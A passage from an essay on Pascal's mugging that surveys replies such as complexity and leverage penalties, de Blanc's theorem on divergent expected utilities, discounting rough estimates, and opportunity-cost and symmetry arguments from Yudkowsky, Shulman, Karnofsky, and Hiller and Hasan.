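The size of the promise might still be evidence about the mugger's honesty, because a liar can name a huge number without having to deliver it. Bayes' rule, which determines how much evidence should change a credence, can be used to calculate how strong this evidence would have to be. Pascal's credence was 10⁻¹⁶, so the promise of 10¹⁸ days was worth 100 units to him. To reduce that to one unit, he would have to think a liar was about 100 times as likely to make that promise as a genuine Operator of the Seventh Dimension. This seems reasonable. For a promise of 10³⁰ days, however, the ratio would have to be 10¹⁴, so a genuine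 operator would need to have less than one chance in 10¹⁴ of naming that number. Suspicion of liars justifies some reduction in credence, but it is hard to see why the reduction should always be large enough to offset the number the mugger names.

### Short names for enormous numbers

Solomonoff induction halves a hypothesis's starting probability for each extra bit in its description. This makes credence fall about as fast as the promise grows, but only if the promised number has no short description. Most large numbers have no description much shorter than their own digits. A typical million-digit number takes about 3.3 million bits to specify, which gives it a probability of roughly one divided by the number itself. But some large numbers have very short descriptions, and the mugger can choose one of those.

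Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) shows where the complexity penalty stops working. Suppose a mugger claims to be a "Matrix Lord", who runs our universe as a simulation, and offers to save a googol (10¹⁰⁰) lives for five dollars. A full description of the Matrix Lord, his mind and his universe might well need more than 332 bits. The penalty would then put the probability of his claim below 2⁻³³², or about 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and the offer would be worth less than one life in expectation. If the mugger instead offers a googolplex lives, or 10 to the power of a googol, the description would have to be more than a googol bits long to keep the expected value below one life, but specifying the larger number adds almost nothing to its length.

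Yudkowsky therefore thinks Bostrom's version misses the original difficulty. He would readily assign a probability below 1 in 10¹⁸ to a stranger being a Matrix Lord, so a promise of 10¹⁸ happy days doesn't trouble him. A mugger can overcome the complexity penalty only by promising a number built by repeated exponentiation.

One possible fix is to penalise hypotheses for the computing time or memory they need, as well as for the length of their descriptions. In his original post, Yudkowsky called this "a hack that solves the problem" but asked, "is it true?" The same penalty would favour the hypothesis that the galaxies are lights on a painted backdrop, since a backdrop takes less computing than real galaxies.

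Another suggestion, from Branwen, is that 3↑↑↑↑3 has a short description in our mathematical notation but might have a very long one in other languages, and that the average length of its description over all languages is perhaps as great as the number itself. But one programming language can always run an interpreter for another, so translating a short program adds only the length of the interpreter, which is the same however large the program's output is. For any given number, one can invent a language in which it has only long descriptions, but the suggestion works only if the average favours such contrived languages heavily.

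### De Blanc's theorem

The complexity penalty also fails to prevent the wider problem that de Blanc found, in which expected utilities don't converge for an agent that considers every computable hypothesis. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* represents the environment as an unknown function that takes a whole number as input and returns another. The agent has tried some inputs and is considering a new one. De Blanc makes three assumptions:

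- The agent gives a positive probability to every computable function that fits what it has observed.
- These probabilities have a computable floor. For each program on a numbered list, a fixed calculation gives a positive figure that the program's probability cannot fall below.
- Utility is unbounded, and its absolute size is always at least that of some unbounded function that a computer could calculate.

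The expected utility of the new input can't converge to a finite value. As we go down the list of programs, we can record the largest output that any of them has given so far for this input. This record overtakes every computable function infinitely often. For each new record, de Blanc constructs a hypothesis that fits all the observations and gives a utility at least as large, in absolute size, as the record. The floor under the probabilities is computable, so one divided by the floor is too, and the record overtakes that infinitely often. Each time it does, the sum gains another term of at least one in absolute size.

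More observation doesn't help. In the version for repeated interaction, de Blanc builds the troublesome environments to agree with everything the agent has seen, so evidence that rules out other environments only makes these more probable. The agent also can't selectively drop them. In the forum discussion *Can you find any reason why this is not a counterexample?*, someone proposes a set of hypotheses whose expected utility converges, but a reply points out that the set leaves out computable functions that fit the data.

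LessWrong's wiki entry on Pascal's mugging warns against misreading the theorem as proof that unbounded utility is inconsistent in itself. De Blanc notes that the theorem may not apply if the agent cares about something other than its own perceptions, as a person cares about their family and not only about seeing them. An uncomputable utility function can also be unbounded and still give every policy a finite expected utility. One example sets the utility of a sequence of perceptions to the length of the shortest program that produces it.

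A prior that makes large stakes improbable avoids de Blanc's argument because its probabilities have no computable floor. The stakes in de Blanc's sequence outgrow every computable function, so probabilities that shrink in proportion to them eventually fall below any floor a computer could calculate. A defender of such a prior needs a reason why probabilities should depend on stakes in this way.

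### The leverage penalty

In response to Yudkowsky's 2007 post, the economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason for the probability to fall as the promise grows. If one person's choice determines what happens to N others, those others can't all have the same power over everyone else. The chance that a person picked at random is the one who decides therefore falls roughly as 1/N. Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty, because it applies to hypotheses that say you have an unusually large influence.

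*Pascal's Muggle* makes the argument more precise by counting. Suppose that at most ten decisions in a person's life settle how it goes, and that at most ten people share responsibility for each. Then at most 100 people can be responsible for any one person's fate. If there are T people, there are at most 100 × T links between a person and someone responsible for them. Anyone responsible for N people accounts for N of these links, so at most 100 × T/N people, or a fraction 100/N of the population, can have that much influence.

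So before you see any evidence, the probability that N lives depend on you, multiplied by N, is at most 100. This bounds p(V) × V without relying on any details of the mugging.

A bound of 100 lives would still do little to protect your five dollars, and Yudkowsky shows that a smaller bound can fail too. If you think the chance that the mugger will save 3↑↑↑3 people is exactly 1/3↑↑↑3, his offer is worth one life in expectation. You might bargain him down to a penny for saving 3↑↑↑3/500 lives. You would give that a probability of 500/3↑↑↑3, so your penny would still buy one expected life. The sum over all hypotheses is also infinite, because a 1/N chance of saving N lives contributes one expected life, a 1/(N + 1) chance of saving N + 1 lives contributes another, and so on without end.

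Yudkowsky responds by applying the leverage and complexity penalties together. A hypothesis with a K-bit description and N lives at stake then has a probability of roughly 2^(−K)/N, so the expected number of lives at stake is roughly 2^(−K). With a suitable way of writing programs, these terms add up to no more than one, so the sum converges. If describing the Matrix Lord takes 332 bits, accepting his offer saves about 10⁻¹⁰⁰ lives in expectation, however many he promises.

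Branwen objects that the leverage penalty makes ordinary large-scale action look hopeless. Any solution to global warming would affect billions or trillions of future people, so we would have to start by giving humanity perhaps a one in a trillion chance of doing anything about it. But this is a starting probability, and evidence can change it. Yudkowsky considers a future with room for about 10⁸⁰ centuries of life that depends on the hundred billion people who have ever lived on Earth. Under the penalty, the starting probability that we are among those people is around 10⁻⁶⁸, which takes about 226 bits of evidence to overcome. Our eyes supply about a million bits a second, and what we see would be extremely rare among the inhabitants of such a future, so it can be enough evidence that we are in this unlikely position.

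Branwen observes that the counting argument sets no limit on the probability if there are infinitely many people, because every one of them could affect N others. Yudkowsky restricts the argument to finite cases and suspects that infinity itself may be the problem.

The counting argument also relies on counting people, but the mugger can promise utility in other forms. He could offer to make N paperclips for an agent that values them. Paperclips make no decisions, so it is not surprising that the agent has power over them and they have none over it. Yudkowsky's broader version counts every event in a chain of causes, so it covers paperclips too. But a mugger could promise one moment of pleasure N times as intense as an ordinary one. This adds only one event, so the penalty would hardly change as N grew.

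### Discounting rough estimates

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues in *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011) that a rough estimate should change our beliefs less than a careful one, which is a different reason for credence to fall. The website BeerAdvocate, for example, scored each beer as if it had ten extra reviews at the site's average of 3.66 stars, so a beer with three five-star reviews scored about 3.97 and one with a hundred scored about 4.88.

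Applied to a mugger, the method starts with what experience suggests about how much good our actions do. Suppose their value follows a normal curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone now claims that an action is worth X, but the claim is so rough that its error has a standard deviation of X. Bayes' rule weights each figure by one divided by its variance, the square of the standard deviation. The prior mean of 0 therefore has a weight of 1, and the claim has a weight of 1/X²:

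(0 × 1 + X × 1/X²) / (1 + 1/X²) = X/(X² + 1)

A claim of 1 leaves an expected value of 0.5, a claim of 10 about 0.1, and a claim of 100 about 0.01. Karnofsky concludes that a threat to harm one person should carry more weight than a threat to harm 100, which should carry more weight than a threat to harm 3↑↑↑3.

The formula justifies refusing the mugger because it assumes that the error grows in proportion to the claim. If the error had a fixed standard deviation s, the adjusted value would be X/(1 + s²), and a large enough X would still justify paying. The normal prior also makes the mugger's prize extremely unlikely from the start, since it gives a chance of only about 10⁻³⁵⁰ that an action is worth more than 40 standard deviations.

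Karnofsky also allows a log-normal curve, under which very large values are less rare. If the prior and the error each have a standard deviation of 1 on the scale of natural logarithms, the expected value is about 1.28 × √X. This grows without limit, like the victim's expected prize in the square-root example. Karnofsky could reply that a mugger's claim may be wrong by far more than a fixed factor. That is plausible, but the protection then depends on a judgement about muggers as well as on Bayes' rule.

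The choice of prior is also open to dispute. GiveWell's post admits that it is unclear whether to compare a deworming charity with other deworming charities, health charities or charities in general. A lifetime of ordinary decisions may also tell us little about whether rare decisions of enormous consequence exist.

### Splitting the offer

In the examples so far, p(V) × V has stayed constant, grown or shrunk as V increased. Branwen argues that only a constant product is safe. If the product grows, the mugger can raise the offer, and if it shrinks, he can divide the offer into small pieces.

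Suppose your wallet is worth one unit to you, and your credence in a promise of V units is 10⁻²/V². The mugger promises 10,000 units for the whole wallet. This offer has an expected value of 10⁻⁶ units, so you refuse. The mugger then makes 10,000 separate offers, each promising one unit for a ten-thousandth of the wallet. Each has an expected value of 10⁻² units, a hundred times its price, so you accept them all. You have now given up the whole wallet for promises totalling 10,000 units, the same trade you refused as a single offer.

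Branwen therefore recommends a credence that falls in proportion to the size of the offer, so that dividing the offer makes no difference. This works only if credence depends on the prize relative to the price, because both shrink when the mugger divides the offer. If credence depends on the prize alone, a victim with a credence of 10⁻⁴/V values every promise at 10⁻⁴, however small the promise, and so would accept 20,000 offers that each cost a twenty-thousandth of the wallet. Yudkowsky's penny bargain has the same weakness, since 500 such bargains would cost five dollars and seem to save 500 expected lives.

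A better protection is to apply the penalty to the total the mugger promises. If Hanson's argument is right, one person is unlikely to have so much influence, and dividing that influence into 500 transactions doesn't reduce the total.

Branwen also claims that learning would limit the damage from a badly chosen proportional prior. An agent that starts out slightly too trusting will accept some muggings, but it will lower its credence each time a mugger fails to deliver, until it stops accepting them. This works only if the agent finds out about the failures in time, which it won't if the mugger promises to deliver in the next life or in another universe.

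### When the mugger produces evidence

A probability low enough to justify refusing the mugger may also be too low for any evidence to raise meaningfully. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky imagines a victim who assigns a probability of about one in a googolplex to being able to save a googolplex lives. The mugger's clothes then turn into robes full of tiny galaxies, a gap edged with blue fire opens in the sky, and people in the next street scream. The victim now accepts that the mugger is a Matrix Lord but still refuses to believe that the lives are at stake.

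The arithmetic supports the refusal. A hypothesis with a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ needs about 100 bits of evidence to become credible, which a person can get by watching 100 coin tosses. A hypothesis with a probability of one in a googolplex needs more than a googol bits. No human experience could provide that much evidence, because a chance rearrangement of the victim's neurons would always be a more likely explanation for the experience than the hypothesis.

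The same prior would interfere with science. Later in Yudkowsky's story, a physicist brings the victim simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the telescope data. If the equations are true, our descendants could use dark energy to support a googolplex people, provided that we don't destroy ourselves first. That would give people alive today enormous influence, so under this prior the victim has to reject the equations.

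Yudkowsky offers a partial reply. Suppose the starting probability of being able to save N people is 1/N, and the fire in the sky is a billion times more likely if the mugger is telling the truth. The probability then rises to 10⁹/N, so the offer is worth a billion lives in expectation. The victim should pay, although the mugger is still almost certainly lying. Whether to pay depends on the strength of the evidence and not on N, so the mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number. Yudkowsky finds this more sensible than ignoring the fire, but he is uneasy about someone paying five dollars when they believe the probability of it doing any good is only 10⁹/3↑↑↑3.

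He thinks he himself would react differently. If he saw the sky open, he would conclude that his original probability had been a mistake and start again. The mugger replies that if billion-to-one evidence would be enough to make you take the claim seriously, then by Bayes' rule your probability must already be around one in a billion. At that probability, a promise of 3↑↑↑3 lives is well worth five dollars even before you see the evidence.

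Yudkowsky replies that imagining evidence is different from seeing it. People with limited computing power don't know everything that their beliefs imply. Someone might give a mathematical statement a 50% probability, then see a helpful intermediate result and realise that they should have given it 90%. Similarly, strong evidence for something you thought almost impossible should make you question both the evidence and your earlier estimate. He admits that revising the earlier estimate breaks the rules of probability and that he has no formal account of when to do it. An agent that follows his advice can respond sensibly to the fire in the sky, but its earlier refusal relied on a probability that it would revise after seeing the fire.

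### Fitting beliefs to a wanted decision

Critics call priors of this kind dogmatic, because people who adopt them seem to decide to keep the wallet first and then choose a belief that justifies it. Yudkowsky raised this worry himself in 2007, writing that how bad an event would be has no effect on whether it happens. The first nuclear physicists, for example, had to calculate whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. They couldn't assume this was improbable just because it would kill so many people.

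The leverage penalty is less open to this objection than a rule that disasters are unlikely, since it concerns how rare it is to have so much influence. With a few billion lives at stake, the physicists could easily have overcome the penalty by noticing that they were building a bomb. But Yudkowsky's later case for the penalty also appeals to its consequences, because he sees no other way to make expected utilities converge. To see whether the penalty could be more than convenient, he asks what the world would have to be like for it to be accurate. The best answer he can find is a multiverse in which each universe has an amount of reality that depends on how simple its program is, and that amount is divided among all the events in the universe. He says he is confused about this idea and calls the whole proposal weak.

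The best defence of dogmatic priors is that we already rely on one. Suppose a coin has landed heads 99 times in a row. If you began by treating every sequence of 100 tosses as equally likely, the chance of heads on the next toss is still one half. To learn anything from the run of heads, you must have assumed from the start that the world tends to follow simple patterns. Experience can't justify that assumption without circularity, but we accept it because we couldn't learn from experience without it. A defender of dogmatic priors says we should likewise accept a penalty on large stakes, because we couldn't make decisions without one.

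The two cases differ because there is no obvious way to learn from evidence without favouring simple patterns, whereas an agent can also avoid divergent expected utilities without changing its beliefs, by bounding its utility function. An agent with a dogmatic prior may also have to assign infinite stakes a probability of exactly zero, which no finite amount of evidence can raise. After a million years in what looked like heaven, such an agent would still have to be certain that its time there would end.

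A defender can reply that probabilities only describe how an agent chooses between gambles. A probability of zero then means that the agent won't act on a possibility, and the person in heaven doesn't have to be certain of anything. But on this reading, a p(V) that falls as fast as 1/V only describes someone who turns the mugger down, and it gives Pascal no reason to do the same.

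## Opportunity-cost replies and rival long shots

According to the opportunity-cost reply, Pascal should refuse the mugger even if he leaves his credence at 10⁻¹⁶ and accepts fanaticism, because the money in his wallet can buy a better long shot. In Bostrom's dialogue, he compares the mugger's offer with one happy day, which is what the money is worth to him. But a consistent fanatic wouldn't spend the money on a happy day if some long shot had a higher expected utility.

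The opportunity-cost reply requires a stronger claim about how good the alternatives are than it first appears to, though it doesn't require bounded utility or a special prior.

### Waiting for a more plausible mugger

An early version of the reply appeared on LessWrong in 2011. Tim Freeman, who doubted that anyone really acts on an unbounded utility function, posted an offer meant to take all the money of anyone who does, but by 7 June nobody had sent him any. In the offer, which he openly called false, he is a god who plays a St. Petersburg game for whoever sends him a dollar and improves the universe by the amount won. If the offer were real, sending the dollar would have infinite expected utility. Freeman argued that readers couldn't rule this out, since he might be lying when he called it false. Any credence above zero still gives the dollar infinite expected utility, and the same is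 true of every dollar after it.

The researcher Carl Shulman replied that even someone with unbounded utility should keep the dollar. If sources of enormous value exist, people are far more likely to reach them by gathering information and developing technology than by paying a stranger on a forum. At the very least, one could keep the money in case a more plausible mugger came along. Shulman allowed that the bet might be worth taking if Freeman first wrote his name on the Moon in craters or turned the Sun into cheese. He thought a bounded utility function usually describes human preferences better, but he objected that Freeman had misjudged what an unbounded one recommends.

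### A fixed alternative only raises the price

Let q be the probability that the best other use of the wallet succeeds, and let U be the utility of success. Pascal should refuse if q × U is greater than p × V, where p is his credence that the mugger will deliver and V is the utility of the promised prize.

Suppose the wallet could instead fund a research project with a 10⁻¹⁰ chance of producing 10¹³ happy days. The project is worth 10⁻¹⁰ × 10¹³ = 1,000 units. The mugger's promise of 10¹⁸ days, at a credence of 10⁻¹⁶, is worth 100, so Pascal should keep the wallet for the project.

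But the mugger can promise any finite amount of utility. If he raises the promise to 10²⁰ days, his offer is worth 10,000 units and Pascal should pay. In general, any promise above qU/p is enough. The project only raises the value of the wallet from 1 to 1,000 units, so the mugger has to make a larger promise.

### A chance at every prize

Pascal needs an alternative that improves as the promise grows. Waiting for the more plausible mugger is one, if that mugger could also deliver any finite amount. Suppose that keeping the wallet gives Pascal a 10⁻¹⁵ chance of meeting and paying such a person, who then delivers. Whatever prize the first mugger names, Pascal is more likely to get one at least as large by waiting than by paying now.

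| Promise | Paying now | Keeping the wallet for the project | Keeping it for a more plausible mugger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ days | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10²⁰ days | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 10³⁰ days | 10¹⁴ | 1,000 | 10¹⁵ |

So the reply requires the stronger premise that, however large the prize, the chance r that refusing brings a prize that large is at least p, the chance that paying does. Chances that don't depend on Pascal's choice, such as the chance that a stranger will make him immortal tomorrow whether or not he pays, add the same amount to both sides and don't affect the comparison.

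If r is also greater than p for some size of prize, refusing stochastically dominates paying. Dominance can rank options when expected utility can't. Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, proposes stochastic dominance as a general decision rule, partly because expected utility fails in cases like the St. Petersburg game. A 10⁻¹⁵ chance of playing that game and a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of playing it both have infinite expected utility, but the first gives a better chance of every prize.

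Tarsney's rule also requires less of an agent than expected utility maximisation does. He shows that uncertainty about the rest of the world can make many ordinary gambles with higher expected value dominant, but not gambles whose advantage comes from a sufficiently small chance of an extreme payoff. An agent who follows only this rule could therefore refuse a mugger without finding a better long shot, whereas Pascal needs one because he maximises expected utility.

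Pascal needs a reason to believe that r is at least p. A later comment on LessWrong points out that the mugger claims both that enormous payoffs are possible and that, if they are, paying him is a better way to get one than the other things Pascal could do with the money. No realistic amount of evidence could make the first claim improbable enough to offset the payoff, but ordinary evidence can easily defeat the second.

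To put this in symbols, let a be Pascal's credence that a prize of the promised size is obtainable at all. If it is, let s be his chance of getting it by paying, and t his chance of getting it by keeping the wallet. Then p = a × s and r = a × t, and he should refuse whenever

a × t × V > a × s × V, which simplifies to t > s

The tiny credence and the huge prize both cancel, so Pascal only has to judge which of two routes to a prize is better, assuming there is a prize.

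That judgement may still be difficult. Pascal's credence that this mugger will deliver is 10⁻¹⁶. If his credence that anyone or anything could supply the prize is 10⁻¹², then s is 10⁻⁴, so a wallet with 10 livres in it must give him better than a one in 10,000 chance of reaching the prize some other way. If he thinks that only this man could supply it, a is 10⁻¹⁵, his credence that the man has the powers he claims. Then s is one in ten, and keeping the wallet would have to do better than that. The reply is convincing only if Pascal takes other sources of vast value much more seriously than he takes the mugger. (It also leaves open how long to hold out for someone better, but that matters only when there is a stream of offers.)

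### Mixed strategies and infinite prizes

Shulman's other objection to Freeman was the one the philosopher Alan Hájek had raised against Pascal's Wager, that tossing a coin to decide whether to wager is worth as much as wagering. Refusing to pay is likewise worth as much as paying, as long as it leaves some chance of changing one's mind tomorrow. The same is true of eating lunch and skipping it, if each leaves some chance of an infinite payoff. Hájek's point therefore defeats the argument for sending the dollar but gives no reason to keep it. It also doesn't apply to Bostrom's mugger, whose prize is finite.

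Shulman suggested using hyperreal numbers to compare infinite prospects, because they include infinite numbers that get smaller when halved and larger when doubled. *Surreal Decisions* (2021) uses the surreal numbers instead, and proves that the utility of a mixture of two prospects is the average of their utilities, weighted by probability. In either system, a larger chance of an infinite prize is better than a smaller chance of the same prize.

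For an infinitely valuable prize, the opportunity-cost reply depends on whether r is greater than p. The ordinary value of the wallet matters only if the two are exactly equal, because any difference between them, multiplied by an infinite utility, outweighs every finite good. The mugger can therefore succeed without raising his promise if he persuades Pascal that paying gives a slightly better chance of the prize than refusing.

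### Many muggers

*How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) makes the fullest case for the stronger premise, in a continuation of Bostrom's dialogue. Pascal first tries assigning a probability of 1/(10⁶ × (x + 1,000)) to the mugger delivering x days of bliss. This probability shrinks as the prize grows, so every promise has an expected value of less than a millionth of a day of bliss. He also guesses that the mugger will promise x days with probability 1/2ˣ.

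The mugger then introduces his Boss. For any promise of x days, she says, there are 2ˣ others like him, all silently promising the same. The 2ˣ cancels Pascal's 1/2ˣ, so the contribution of each possible x now approaches a millionth of a day as x grows, and the sum over all x is infinite. Pascal thinks there is only a one-in-1,000-quadrillion chance that her story is true, but an infinite sum multiplied by that probability is still infinite. He then picks a steeper function. When the mugger asks why, Pascal admits that his only reason is to avoid paying.

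A Mysterious Stranger then tells Pascal to consider what might happen if he refuses. One of the mugger's friends might give him 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss for refusing. The mugger calls this outlandish, but his own argument relied on Pascal giving some credence to anything metaphysically possible, so the mugger can't assign this possibility a probability of zero. Many people in the alley may have plans for Pascal, and some may reward him for keeping his wallet.

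This resembles the reply to Pascal's Wager that there are many possible gods, but Hiller and Hasan attach conditions to it, one of which concerns salience. A possibility is decision-theoretically salient if the agent includes it in the calculation, either individually or as part of a large series. The mugger makes a remote benefit of payment salient, while the matching benefits of refusing stay out of the calculation because nobody has mentioned them. Pascal may discount the newly salient possibility only if a previously non-salient one cancels it.

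The other condition is symmetry, which requires each unlikely outcome of paying to be matched by an unlikely outcome of refusing with the same probability and reward. If there is a series of such outcomes, Pascal must be able to pair its members one to one with those of another series. For example, the wallet might grow wings and fly into the mugger's sink if Pascal hands it over, or into Pascal's own sink if he keeps it. As far as he can tell, these outcomes are equally probable, so he can leave both out of his calculation.

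Pascal first offers a simpler defence, claiming that all scenarios that break the laws of nature have the same minimal probability. The Stranger rejects this because some of these scenarios are combinations of others and must be less probable than their parts. The pairing requires only that each remote outcome has a partner, not that all remote outcomes are equally likely.

Hiller and Hasan stress that they do not discount probabilities for being small. The mugger might knock Pascal out in the next few seconds, and one can divide that risk into billions of tiny ones, each for a different fraction of a second. None of them is negligible just because it is tiny, since stepping back lowers every one. Likewise, a frivolous drive has a slight chance of making the climate worse and a slight chance of making it better, but harm is more probable, so the driver should take that chance into account.

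### Why equality is fragile

Shulman thinks Pascal should refuse, and so do Hiller and Hasan, but for different reasons. Shulman thinks refusing gives a better chance of a vast prize, so r is greater than p. Hiller and Hasan treat the chances as equal, so Pascal should refuse because of the wallet's ordinary value. On their account, he can spend his 10 livres on a happy day, whereas on Shulman's, he should save the money for the better long shot if his utility really is unbounded.

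This freedom requires the probabilities to match exactly, and Yudkowsky objected to cancelling finite prizes for the same reason. Hiller and Hasan accept that if the two sides don't balance, Pascal may have to take the offer.

They answer that Pascal's credences have to balance, not the objective chances. Some possibilities may in fact be more probable than others, but if Pascal has no idea which side the difference favours, his expected difference in probability is zero, and multiplying it by a huge prize still gives zero. This is a good reply as long as he has no information about the direction, but the mugger will say that he has just provided some.

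### The mugger's word as evidence

The mugger has promised Pascal a reward for handing over his wallet, and nobody has promised him anything for refusing. Hiller and Hasan reply with Bayes' rule. A being who could grant quadrillions of days of bliss would hardly bother with a wallet, but a con man would. The mugger is therefore more likely to ask for the wallet if he lacks superpowers than if he has them, so his request should lower Pascal's credence that he has them.

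That seems right about the powers, but symmetry depends on something else as well. Suppose Pascal starts with a credence of 10⁻¹⁵ that the man has the powers, and thinks an ordinary con man is ten times as likely to make this speech as a real Operator of the Seventh Dimension. His credence falls to about 10⁻¹⁶. But if the man does have the powers, Pascal now has some idea of how he will use them. Say there would be a one in ten chance that he rewards people for paying, as he promised, and a one in 1,000 chance that he rewards them for refusing. Then:

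- the chance of a reward from him for paying is 10⁻¹⁶ × 10⁻¹ = 10⁻¹⁷
- the chance of a reward from him for refusing is 10⁻¹⁶ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻¹⁹

The speech has made Pascal more sceptical, but a reward for paying is still 100 times as likely as a reward for refusing. For the two to be equally likely, Pascal would have to think that a genuine Operator is as likely to do the opposite of what he promised as to do it. There is little evidence about how Operators behave, but people tend to keep their word, and even a weak analogy between people and Operators makes a kept promise more likely than its opposite.

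The premise can still hold if refusing gives Pascal at least a 10⁻¹⁷ chance of getting the prize from another source, such as a different benefactor or a future technology. Here the argument from Bayes' rule does help, because the mugger talks like a con man, which is evidence against his powers but not against those of other possible benefactors, even though they have promised Pascal nothing. However, this is now Shulman's argument rather than one from symmetry, and Pascal has to judge whether the other sources really are more promising.

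### When the price has no other use

Pascal could spend the money in his wallet on another long shot, but a mugger might ask for something he couldn't use that way. Suppose the mugger promises 10¹⁸ happy days if Pascal raises his left hand. Raising it costs Pascal no money and doesn't stop him from looking for a better offer tomorrow.

Shulman's argument does not help here, so only the symmetry argument remains. Somebody might reward Pascal for keeping his hand down, just as somebody might reward him for raising it. But the only offer he has received promises a reward for raising it, which gives him a slight reason to think that raising it is the better choice. If he has unbounded utility and no reason on the other side, he should raise his hand. This result matters even though raising a hand is harmless, because a mugger could ask in the same way for something humiliating or painful that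 takes no money and only a moment.

A small price causes a similar problem. Suppose again that keeping all 10 livres gives Pascal a 10⁻¹⁵ chance of a prize, and that this chance is proportional to the money he keeps, so each livre contributes 10⁻¹⁶. If the mugger wants the whole wallet, Pascal should refuse, because 10⁻¹⁵ is greater than the mugger's 10⁻¹⁶ chance of delivering. If the mugger wants only half a livre, Pascal should pay, because keeping it contributes only 5 × 10⁻¹⁷.

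Under the stronger premise, the mugger can't persuade Pascal by promising more but can by asking for less, so the opportunity-cost reply protects large sums better than small ones. A smaller sum is worth less to the alternative, and asking for less gives Pascal no reason to trust the mugger less. A project's chance of success need not be exactly proportional to the money it receives, since half a livre may make no difference on its own. But if Pascal doesn't know how much a project needs, any small sum has some chance of completing it, and the average effect may be close to proportional.

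### A mugger with plausible facts

The opportunity-cost reply is easiest to defend when the mugger is a crank. The man in the pub in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* is harder to dismiss because his prize comes from published research. The Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years. With a billion people alive at a time, there could be some ten quadrillion (10¹⁶) future lives, and all of them would be lost if humanity died out soon.

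He tells Pascal that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will kill everyone. The only laboratory close to a vaccine belongs to the brewery that makes Pascal's ale, and it needs another £2 to keep its electricity on. This is the only pub that sells the beer, and the man has left his wallet at home. Pascal gives the plague a probability of one in a billion and, if it is real, gives a pint a one-in-a-million chance of making the difference. The joint probability is 10⁻¹⁵, so buying a pint saves an expected 10⁻¹⁵ × 10¹⁶ = 10 lives.

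Pascal objects that humanity will probably die out before the billion years are up. He puts the chance at 99%, so the mugger divides the value of the pint by 100, to 0.1 lives. At the mugger's figure of 20,000 days to a life, that is 2,000 days of life for £2 (the mugger says 200 in the dialogue, an arithmetical slip), and Pascal buys the pint.

Pascal gives in too soon, because he never asks what else £2 could do for the same future. Suppose, for illustration, that spending £1 billion on preventing pandemics would lower the risk of extinction by one in a million. If each pound contributes equally, it lowers the risk by 10⁻¹⁵, and £2 lowers it by 2 × 10⁻¹⁵. This is twice the pint's effect, so he should give the money to pandemic prevention.

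The mugger can't make his offer the better option by promising more, because both options protect the same future. If he adds that humanity might settle other planets, the donation becomes more valuable in the same proportion. The stronger premise is also easier to justify here than in the alley, since Pascal can compare what is known about vaccine research with what a stranger has told him over a drink. Even if the story is true, the laboratory needs Pascal's £2 and the mugger does not.

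But the result depends on the figures. If £1 billion lowered the risk by only one in ten million, £2 would lower it by 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, and the pint would be the better long shot. Pascal would then have to buy it, even though he thought the odds against its doing any good were a quadrillion to one. Shulman's remark about craters on the Moon allows for a similar case, since the mugger's long shot can turn out to be the best supported. A fanatic would then have no further objection. Anyone who still thinks Pascal should refuse must be objecting to fanaticism, which the opportunity-cost reply was meant to leave in place.

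### From the grocery shop to the apple

Balfour's mugger warns Pascal that the future of humanity will go on mugging him for the rest of his life. He gives the example of choosing between two grocery shops, one of which is on a road that passes an important diplomatic building. If Pascal drives there, he is slightly more likely to collide with an envoy who is about to secure a peace treaty, which slightly raises the chance of nuclear war. The mugger concludes that Pascal should use the other shop, even if he likes it less.

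Pascal replies with his own story. The shop near the diplomats has calming light-blue packaging, and the other shop's is fierce orange. If he helps the blue shop stay in business, some future leader may shop there and be less inclined to make a rash decision. He suggests that the risks on both sides balance out and that he may choose the shop he prefers. The mugger agrees that one can tell such stories about any action, but denies that they are all equally plausible and argues that even the smallest difference in probability decides the matter.

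Hiller and Hasan reject Balfour's conclusion because they think at least some of the risks he describes are symmetrical. The choice between shops is a plausible example, since Pascal has made up a story for each side and may have no idea which shop the total effect favours. If he knew that the envoy drives past at noon on Tuesdays, he would have a reason to go at another time, which seems sensible if he loses nothing by it. But as his information improves, exact symmetry becomes rarer, and each new fact can give him a reason that outweighs everything he ordinarily cares about in a shop.

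Freeman had raised the same worry about Shulman's argument. He said he didn't much care whether anyone sent him a dollar. He wanted to know whether a hungry person with an apple could decide to eat it by thinking about hunger and apples, or would first have to consider which unlikely gods might approve. Shulman's argument gives a reason not to send the dollar, but only because pursuing some other remote possibility would be a better use of it, so remote possibilities would still determine every choice.

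Shulman answered that if a theory implies that people should give in to a mugger, it also implies that they should eat lunch. A hungry person is less likely to achieve their aims, finite or infinite, so someone who cares only about remote goals still has reason to eat, stay healthy and save money. Another participant asked what was wrong with making the decision to eat lunch depend on larger aims. Someone with strong evidence that skipping lunch would help them do more important work might well skip it.

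Freeman thought this missed the point, because the apple was supposed to be trivial and the reply had turned it into a matter of survival. He also objected that nobody can weigh a million unlikely gods before eating, so in practice the decision will depend on whichever gods somebody has mentioned in the last minute. This is the problem of salience again, and it lets a mugger influence even someone who never pays him. One reply was that a person can skip weighing each god, estimate that being alive and well fed serves most goals, and eat.

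That works for food and money, which are useful for almost anything, but less well for things that are pleasant without being useful. Someone on the last day of their life can't use the energy from an apple to pursue a distant goal, so all they can get from eating it is pleasure. If their utility is unbounded, the slightest evidence that leaving the apple uneaten would help bring about some vast good could outweigh that pleasure. They can enjoy the apple if the remote effects cancel exactly, as Hiller and Hasan propose, but otherwise prudence gives them no reason to eat it.

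The gap is wider for choices that affect whole societies. A commenter on a forum post titled *Why I'm a fanatic* argues that someone who cares about infinite value has no real interest in whether the future is full of happy people, and should fund a stable totalitarian hellscape if it offered a marginally better chance of infinite value. The commenter also suggests an extreme way to wait for a better long shot, by filling the universe with computers that look for the best way to produce infinite value and letting them run until its heat death before trying to act.

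## Sure-thing replies and the preference for a certain good

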